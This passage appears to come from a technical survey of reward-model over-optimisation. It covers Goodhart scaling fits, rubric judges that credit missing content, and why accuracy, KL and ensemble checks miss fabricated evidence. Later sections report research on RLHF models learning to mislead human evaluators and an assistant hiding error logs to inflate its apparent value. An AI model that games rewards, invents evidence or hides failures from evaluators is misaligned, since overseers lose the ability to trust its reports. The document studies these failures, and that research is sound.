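The square root arises from selecting the best of many answers. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 10 random answers is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. This gain grows roughly with the square root of log n, and the KL divergence of best-of-n grows with log n, so even a perfect scorer would produce gains roughly proportional to d, the square root of the divergence. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a theoretical bound for a softened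 form of best-of-n that combines a gain growing with the square root of the divergence and an error term that comes from using a proxy.

In the best-of-n formula, α is the gold score initially gained per unit of d, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d. They interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as regressional Goodhart, the part of the optimisation that selects for noise. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, but a blind spot could bend the curve in the same way, so the fit alone is not enough to identify the cause.

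### A worked peak

Suppose α is 1, β is 0.25 and the proxy score is 1.2d. These values are illustrative and not fitted to data.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 4.80 | 0 |

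The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2, and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is 4. The peak is broad, so between n = 16 and n = 1,000 the gold score stays between 0.90 and 1.00 while the proxy score rises by almost 80%. Someone who drew a few hundred answers per prompt would lose little quality but, judging by the proxy score, would greatly overestimate the improvement.

The height of the peak is α²/4β. Halving β would therefore double it, and would also move it out to d = 4.

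For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it reaches a maximum of 1.36 at a KL divergence of about 7 and returns to zero at about 55. The coefficients for reinforcement learning and best-of-n come from separate fits, so these numbers can't be used to compare the two methods. In the experiments, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak than best-of-n, but at a much larger divergence.

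The best-of-n formula is better supported than the one for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start of training.

### Larger reward models and more data

Gao and colleagues held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and varied the size of the proxy. As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, so larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score began to fall. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size.

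Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started from a better position, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without a measurable gain in gold score, and its effect resembled stopping early. The researchers warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

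More data helped only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score over training once, but training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one in which the best achievable gain grows with

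$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The reasoning is again about selection. M comparisons can reveal the quality of at most 2M answers, and the best of that many normally distributed values grows with the square root of log M. Divergence beyond about log M therefore has no further information to draw on.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, while log M without the square root explained 99.0%. Returns diminish quickly under both versions. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

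In both studies the gold model supplied the labels, and neither study measured whether evidence supported the claims in an answer. An example from Gao and colleagues shows how much a gold score can differ from a fact check. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 chose "A sponge", the usual answer, which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a description of a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose a definition of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

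### A judge that credits what is not there

Many developers now use rubric judges to train models on open-ended questions. The reward is the weighted share of a prompt's criteria that the judge credits. The judge may credit criteria that the answer does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to separate these two failures.

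They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference between the two rewards must come from the judges. The panel only approximates the truth. Its unanimous rejections scored about 80 out of 100 against those of human experts on macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight.

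Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this "exploitation rate" rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Part of the rise may come from how it is measured. Once a policy meets most of the criteria it can meet, few genuine gains remain, so the judge's mistakes make up more of any new credit. But progress did stop, according to the panel's own scores. On medical questions with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by the middle of training and ended at 0.36, while the weak judge's reward kept rising.

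HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, showed a similar pattern. The weak-judge policy improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. (Mahmoud and colleagues put this loss at 25% of the gain, but their table of scores gives 19%.) The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 and kept nearly all of its gain. In this experiment, the gap grew mostly because the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had levelled off.

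The researchers collected 53,447 cases of mistaken credit and used language models to sort them by the judge's error:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something implicit or missing as if the answer had stated it.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific claim.

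Most of these errors concern things the answer left out. If a criterion requires a particular warning and the judge infers it from context, the judge has supplied a claim the answer never made. The cases closest to an unsupported claim, 16.6% of the total, are those in which the answer made the main claim but omitted a required reason, contrast or qualification. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was similar for both and hardly changed during training. These figures give no evidence that the policy learned to exploit missing reasons in particular.

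### A diagnostic from the policy's own probabilities

The panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a sign of trouble in the policy itself. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, drew ten answers to each question, and calculated how probable the policy found each answer with the rubric and without it. The "self-internalization gap" is

$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

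where x is the question, C the rubric and y an answer that the policy wrote with the rubric in view. The average is per token. If Δ is −0.3, a typical token is about 1.35 times as probable with the rubric as without it. As the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks for, Δ rises towards zero.

Within each of the four runs, Δ followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, Δ peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell, whereas the weak judge's reward was highest at or near the end. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore suggest using Δ to decide when to stop training. They repeated the medical experiment with policies of up to 32 billion parameters, and stopping at the peak of Δ left the panel reward at most 0.13% below its best value. Stopping at the peak of the weak judge's reward left it between 0.45% and 1.81% below,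 so the practical benefit of using Δ was small in these runs.

The diagnostic also depends on how the policy behaves with the rubric in its prompt. A policy that invents a reference when asked for one would probably do so then too. If it learned to invent references without the rubric, Δ would move towards zero, which would look like progress. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this case.

### Rubrics that reward adding material

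To look for faults in the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the starting policy with the medical policy trained against the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same models preferred the starting policy on 78.4%. Their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
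|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%. During training the policy met more of the first type and slightly fewer of the second, and its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. This resembles the padding that resulted from the sufficiency checker, although here the judge could be applying the rubric correctly.

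The instructions for the comparison without a rubric may have exaggerated the contrast. The panel was told to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. On HealthBench, whose rubrics give more weight to penalties, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

Unlike Gao and colleagues, Mahmoud and colleagues measured factual errors separately. When they compared answers to the same question from different stages of training, those that met more of the "contains something" criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the correlation with the share of claims that were incorrect was about zero. The rubric probably rewarded extra claims, some of which were wrong, rather than favouring wrong claims in particular. Mahmoud and colleagues describe these results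 as correlational because they did not change the rubrics and retrain.

An incorrect claim is also different from an unsupported one. The panel members who rated factual correctness saw the question and the two answers without any sources. They could mark down a claim they recognised as false, but could easily miss an invented reference for a plausible claim.

### Training on part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a larger fall in the gold score and tested a remedy. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, for the gold score. Every 20 steps, both judges graded answers to held-out questions.

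For the 8-billion-parameter policy on difficult HealthBench questions, the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened from 29 percentage points to as much as 44. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell by about 3 points, so most of the widening came from the proxy score rising to 72%. On ResearchQA, a set of questions about research topics, the gold score fell from 67.5% to 46%. Nearly all the disagreement was over criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and the gold judge rejected. At step 600 on ResearchQA, these made up 43.4% of all criteria, while those with the opposite verdicts made up only 0.1%.

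Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge would shift the whole gold-score curve up or down, but could not make it fall while the proxy score rose. They acknowledge that a judge whose errors change with the policy could cause such a fall.

To remedy this, they remove a random selection of criteria at every training step, keeping at least three, and calculate the reward from the rest. They score all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the scores are comparable, and use the full rubric for evaluation.

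On average, this does not change which answers the reward favours. Suppose two answers are each ahead of their group by 4 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If the method drops each criterion half the time, both are ahead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 points for the first answer and 1 point for the second. The method therefore makes the training signal noisier for answers that rely on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

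Removing about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's average gold score late in training by 2.0 points on HealthBench and 7.0 points on ResearchQA. The peaks were about the same, so the benefit came from a slower decline. On ResearchQA the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Removing 60% of the criteria on medical questions did slightly worse than removing none.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and removing each group as a whole. They report that this improved the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

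These figures come from single runs, except for the 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, which has two runs with each kind of dropout. Ordinary dropout scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% without dropout. Grouped dropout scored higher than ordinary dropout in one pair of runs and lower in the other. Differences of 2 or 3 points could therefore be due to chance, though the 7-point gain on ResearchQA is harder to attribute to chance.

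Yang and colleagues did not measure factual support separately, but their description of the answers suggests that the fall on ResearchQA came from a lack of content rather than from unsupported claims. Late in training, the policy without dropout filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer ran to the maximum length. ResearchQA also has criteria about citations, but these cannot explain why dropout helped, because the gold judge marked almost none of them as met at step 600, whether or not the policy had trained with dropout (between 0% and 0.5% for the 8-billion-parameter policies).

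Dropout also gives the judge no new information. A judge that cannot tell a real study from an invented one still cannot do so when it scores only half the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes the related criticism that such methods act during training and leave the rubric's defects in place. It proposes repairing the rubric before training.

### An experiment with a known cause

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a known bias into the reward so that they would not have to infer why the scores diverged. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary rubric judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a specific format. They tried each bonus on two datasets. In six of the eight runs, the proxy score kept rising while the score without the bonus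 fell or levelled off.

These researchers also trained a policy without any bonus, so they could estimate the harm each bonus did. On HealthBench, the starting policy scored 42.8. Training without a bonus raised this to 47.4, and training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Self-praise is a claim about an answer's quality made without evidence, so of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that rewarding an unsupported claim can cause the damage.

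On the instruction-following dataset, the policies began exploiting the favoured words at about step 116, the format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. This order matched how often each feature appeared in good answers early in training. Compared with poor answers, good answers used favoured words slightly more often and self-praise much less often. If the same pattern holds for evidence, a policy would quickly find a bonus for citations wherever good answers tend to cite sources. Wang, Hao and colleagues did not test a bonus for citations or any other sign of factual support.

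## Why the usual checks do not show the gap

Wang, Hao and colleagues could measure the harm from each bonus because they had added it and could subtract it. Developers who train against an ordinary reward model do not know its faults in advance, so they rely on routine checks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, recommends watching the KL divergence, the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration, the policy's probabilities for preferred and rejected answers, and answers with extreme scores. None of these checks measures whether evidence supports a claim.

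### An argument in three premises

The case for thinking that routine checks miss the gap has three premises:

1. Optimisation makes high-scoring answers more common, whatever the reason for their scores.
2. An answer without evidence can score as well as one with evidence, and the policy can often produce it more easily.
3. The checks in use depend on the same features of the text as the proxy score.

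If all three hold, a rising score looks the same whether answers have improved or invented evidence has become more convincing. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* proposes a general version of this argument as a hypothesis. It suggests that reducing many human aims to one number gives very different behaviours the same score, and that optimisation then drifts towards whatever is easiest to produce. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument might receive the same score, though this is not a measured result.

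Best-of-n favours high-scoring answers by definition, and reinforcement learning favours them if the policy already gives some of them. But a blind spot pushes the policy towards invention only if something that accompanies invention, such as an extra citation, raises the score. For instance, the policy learned almost nothing from the outcome-only checker that Arunkumar and colleagues built.

For an obscure point, inventing a source is easier for a policy than citing a real one. It can cite a real source only if it has retained that source from its training data or can look it up, whereas an invented source only has to look like a citation. For a famous result, however, the real source may be the most likely thing for the policy to write.

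Scorers can also tell some true claims from false ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) is a test in which a scorer must pick the best of four answers, so random guessing would score 25%. The 21 best scorers overall got between 67% and 87% on its factuality questions. A policy that invents facts would therefore lose marks on many ordinary subjects, and inventing them would raise its score mainly on subjects where the scorer can't tell true from false.

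As in the earlier definition of a blind spot, z is everything the scorer can read in an answer, and the proxy score is f(z). If a check also depends only on z, its result is h(z), and it cannot separate a real survey from an invented one with the same z either. Adding more checks of this kind would not help.

But h and f may be different functions, so a check can still reveal a fault that is visible in the text. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives an example from harmlessness training, in which the policies began to refuse innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, but a second reward model that was not used in training penalised them. Both models read only text, which is enough to recognise a needless refusal.

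The argument is therefore strongest when invented details look real and neither the scorer nor the checker has the correct information about the subject.

### The training score

A rising training score shows that the optimiser works, but the score would rise in much the same way whether the policy had learned to find better evidence or to invent it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that a high score is not enough, and that the final system also needs to be evaluated with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

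Reading the highest-scoring answers can help. Anyone who read them in Gao and colleagues' experiment would have noticed the tornado full of debris. But a reader would probably accept an invented survey with a plausible result unless they tried to find the survey.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The most common test of a reward model is held-out accuracy, the share of preference pairs kept out of its training data in which it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. But the answers in those pairs usually come from older models, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* points out that policy training applies the reward model only to what the current policy writes.

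Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the outcome of optimisation. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels each time. They then treated each reward model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they calculated

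$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

where J is the average gold score, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy optimised against the proxy, and π* the policy optimised against the gold model itself. A value of 1 means that using the proxy cost nothing.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, so accuracy is informative, but less so for PPO, the stronger optimiser. Proxies with similar accuracy still behaved quite differently. The gold score hardly fell as optimisation continued with one gold model, but fell noticeably for nearly every proxy with another.

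Randomly flipped labels are also a mild test, because they mostly produce noise. For errors that are normally distributed and independent of quality, Wen, Lou and colleagues derived the relationship between accuracy and over-optimisation as an integral, which they solved numerically. It simplifies to

$$\text{real share of the gain} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

where a is the accuracy. At 65% accuracy, about a fifth of any gain in proxy score is real. At 75% it is a half, and at 90% it is nine-tenths.

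This formula can be badly wrong when the proxy has a blind spot. In the earlier worked example with fabricated evidence, the faulty proxy picked the better of two random answers about 93% of the time. The formula would estimate that 95% of its gains are real, but the expected gold score stopped rising at a proxy score of about 1.9.

Accuracy is an average, so it can also hide a fault that affects few pairs. Suppose 2% of the held-out pairs depend on whether a citation is real. A reward model that got all of them wrong would lose only 2 percentage points of accuracy, and one that guessed would lose 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that high accuracy can coexist with systematic failure on a subgroup of prompts. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations, which emphasise a reward model's weaknesses, predict the results of training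 better than average performance does.

The best evidence in favour of accuracy comes from *RewardBench 2*, which used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it chose, and the factuality questions were the most predictive part. However, choosing from 16 answers is light optimisation, with a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats.

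The same researchers trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, and the benchmark was much less useful there. It could identify poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the top scorers hardly helped when they and the policy were built from different models. The results also came from the best checkpoint of each run, so a policy that improved and then deteriorated would still have counted as a success. *RewardBench 2* concludes that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

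Accuracy predicts even less in other settings. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with their performance in best-of-n and 0.37 with PPO, and two existing benchmarks did worse. These correlations are very uncertain because they appear to come from only six reward models. The published values are all multiples of 1/35, as they would be for a ranking of six.

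One remedy is to measure accuracy on the policy's own answers. When Wen, Lou and colleagues tried this, the correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. This is evidence against blaming old answers alone for the failure of held-out accuracy. But the test answers seem to have come from the policy before optimisation, so they would not include whatever it learned to write later.

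Calibration was no better at predicting outcomes. A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people prefer each answer. In the same study, calibration error had a correlation of only 0.17 with best-of-n outcomes and 0.06 with PPO outcomes.

Finally, a feature that predicts quality in existing answers may not predict it in the answers a policy writes after training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward as a mixture of true quality and a spurious feature that preference data favours. It describes a case in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand. Citations could be such a feature. If careful writers produced most of the cited answers in the held-out pairs, a reward model that favoured citations would judge those pairs correctly but misjudge the answers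 of a policy that had learned to add a citation to everything.

### KL divergence

KL divergence does not show whether a policy has improved. Suppose that training raises the share of answers that cite an invented source from p to q, and leaves the relative probabilities of all other answers unchanged. The divergence is

$$q \log \frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

A rise from 5% to 50% gives 0.83 nats. The result would be the same if the share of answers citing a real source had risen from 5% to 50%.

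The divergence is even smaller if fabrication is already common. About 40% of the answers that Naboulsi's post-trained models gave to plain questions contained a fabricated citation. Raising that rate from 40% to 70% would add only 0.18 nats of divergence, slightly less than the upper bound for choosing the better of two answers.

A large divergence is a useful warning that the reward model may be scoring unfamiliar answers, but a small one does little to show even that the answers are familiar. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the answers in preference data often come from another model, so a policy can stay close to its starting point and still write answers unlike those the reward model has seen.

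A strong enough KL penalty can prevent visible over-optimisation. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, a single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to stop the gold score from falling, but this penalty made the final gold score substantially lower.

### A limit on the score

Another approach is to stop training once the proxy score reaches a certain level. *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) describes over-optimisation as beginning above a particular reward value, where the reward model no longer correlates with human preferences. It credits this to Ted Moskovitz and colleagues.

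Someone has to find that value, which requires a gold score, and it may not apply to another policy. In the worked example, the expected gold score peaks where p(s)(1 − p(s)) = 1/7, which means that about 17% of the answers with that proxy score are fabricated. How soon selection reaches this point depends on how often the policy fabricates evidence to begin with:

| Share of all answers fabricated | Proxy score at which the gold score peaks |
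|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 |
| 5% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.3 |

A developer who found the limit of 1.9 with one policy and reused it for a policy that fabricates four times as often would stop far too late, and the proxy score would not show this. A limit on the score also leaves the policy free to change in ways that do not affect the score, which is consistent with what Dai and colleagues found when they tested constrained PPO.

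### Disagreement among reward models

Developers can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues made the early case for this in 2023. They trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. They then combined the scores in three ways: by taking the average, by taking the lowest score, and by subtracting a penalty for disagreement,

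$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \Big(R_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_j R_j\Big)^2$$

where k is the number of reward models and λ is the weight of the penalty.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither taking the lowest score nor penalising disagreement led to over-optimisation. With a quarter of the training labels flipped, all three ways of combining scores raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model, although the plain average still over-optimised. With PPO, taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement both reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.01 prevented it.

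These results were encouraging, but all five reward models learned from one gold model's labels, and the flipped labels added random errors. Averaging or comparing models works well on random errors because each model makes somewhat different ones.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, and made five reward models from each version. They repeated this for three tasks and three sizes of model. Reward models of the same size for the same task had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But when choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time, a difference that their accuracy did not show.

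Ensembles helped, particularly when their members came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-n selection of Reddit summaries, the chosen summaries beat ordinary ones 85.3% of the time with a single large reward model, 87.3% with five from the same pretraining run, and 90% with five from different runs.

Some faults remained because every member of the ensemble shared them. A policy trained as a helpful assistant came to write about half of its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the original post. The researchers suggest that all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way when far from the training data.

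In one of their tasks, the reward models had access to a news article and judged whether it supported the claims in a summary. The policy's summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, and ensembles made little difference. The policy could avoid unsupported claims most easily by making fewer specific claims.

The hypothetical numbers below show why disagreement can detect an unfamiliar answer but miss an invented citation. The last column uses λ = 0.5.

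| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest | With disagreement penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar wording | 5, 1, 3, 4, 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Familiar wording, invented citation | 3.1, 3.0, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The five models agree about the invented citation because none of them has information about whether the source exists. Their agreement suggests that they learned the same thing, but it is weak evidence that what they learned is right.

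Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several designs, including reward models that share a network except for their final layers, models that differ only in a small set of added parameters, and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. These designs may make errors more varied, but the models still learn from preference data. The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested all favoured vague answers after training on the same data.

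### When the gold score has the same blind spot

So far, the gold score has revealed what the checks missed. But a gold model trained on preferences may be no better than the proxy at checking evidence.

Suppose that, in the worked example, a gold model gave fabricated answers the same extra point as the proxy did and deducted nothing for the fabrication. The proxy and gold scores would be identical for every answer. At a proxy score of 4, researchers would report a gold score of 4 and no over-optimisation, even though the expected true value was −0.45.

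Real gold models probably fall between these extremes, since they encode some facts. Evidence suggests that the choice of evaluator matters. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with PaLM 2, a general Google language model that had not been trained on it. With PaLM 2 as the evaluator, they found more cases where further training made the answers worse. They concluded that an evaluator trained on the same preferences can overestimate a policy's performance.

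They raise a similar doubt about an earlier experiment by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, who trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset, then used one to train the policy and the other to measure it. A gap between the two scores appeared as the policy moved away from its starting point. But both reward models started from language models pretrained on the same data, so the gap may have understated the over-optimisation.

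A judge from a different model family reduces this problem but does not provide access to the sources. A gap between the proxy and gold scores is therefore evidence that at least one of them is faulty, but the lack of a gap is weak evidence that claims are supported.

### People who approve wrong answers

Human judgement is usually the last check on a reward model. Casper and colleagues note that developers normally evaluate the model indirectly, by training a policy against it and asking people to judge the results. Those people can look things up, but the test still relies on human approval, as the training did, so the two are likely to fail together.

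In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how serious this is using two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the questions they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so a program was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated the people in a pilot study, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

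The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each question and could see the passage, and 10 students with programming experience, who had 10 minutes for each program and could run and test it. They did not know which version of the model had produced an answer, and they earned more for correct judgements. The false positive rate is how often they accepted a wrong answer, measured only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

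| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Human approval alone would have shown an improvement in all three cases, although the models became hardly any more correct. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

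Carelessness does not explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540 before training). Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after training, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

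The model fabricated evidence both before and after training, but its fabrications, which had sometimes been irrelevant or nonsensical, were more convincing after training. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The evaluators had the passage and could have checked it, but they had only three minutes to search its 5,000 tokens. This part of the study is qualitative, so we do not know how much of the rise in errors came from fabrication and how much from selective quotation or faulty logic.

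When Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often. This is good evidence that the faulty reward caused the problem. It also limits the premise that unsupported answers are an easier way to earn reward, because they lose that advantage if the reward can distinguish them from supported ones.

The study used small models that are now several generations old, and it gave evaluators strict time limits. Evaluators with an afternoon and good reference material might do far better, though developers could rarely arrange that for more than a sample of answers. The researchers also tested a classifier that uses the model's internal activations instead of human judgement. It was almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little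 better than guessing on the models in this study.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, explain in formal terms why approval and quality can separate. Their model has an AI system that goes through a sequence of states s, with a true value G(s). The evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)) about which sequence s′ really took place. Training on the evaluator's comparisons then recovers the apparent value

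$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

Two sequences that look the same to the evaluator have the same apparent value, whatever their true values.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software. It can hide error messages, and a failed installation then leaves the same empty log as no attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt succeeds half the time, and that the true values are 10 for a success, −5 for a failure the user knows about, −6 for a hidden failure and 0 for no attempt. If the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure, so an empty log has an apparent value of 0.2 × (−6), or −1.2.

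| Behaviour | Apparent value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt, show any errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attempt, hide any errors | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| No attempt | −1.2 | 0 |

Training would keep teaching the assistant to hide errors until the evaluator believed that more than 83% of empty logs hid a failure. The score would rise from 2.5 to 4.4 while the true value fell.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which a policy looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does and the evaluator overestimates it more. They also define overjustification, in which a policy gives up some true value to avoid being underestimated. For example, an assistant might produce pages of unwanted logs to show that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy looks best to the evaluator but is not truly best, it must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly best policy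 that does not look best.

The theorem assumes that each sequence always produces the same observation, that comparison data is unlimited, and that evaluators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to their beliefs. It covers only optimal policies and does not establish how large the fault will be. The researchers argue that real evaluators are likely to cause problems at least as bad.

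The same problem applies to citations. A user who reads a chatbot's summary of a web search does not see the pages the search found. If the search found nothing useful, an answer that cites an invented source looks more successful than one that honestly says so.

More feedback may not help, because Lang and colleagues prove that evaluators' comparisons might leave the true values undetermined even if the training system knew exactly what the evaluators believe. For instance, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so no number of comparisons can show how much the user minds the difference. In four small simulations, training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of those to luck. Standard training found it in none.

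The apparent and true values are equal on average in the special case where evaluators know exactly how the policy behaves and reason perfectly. For example, evaluators who knew how often a chatbot invents its sources could discount its citations, but they would have to learn that rate by some means other than reading its answers.

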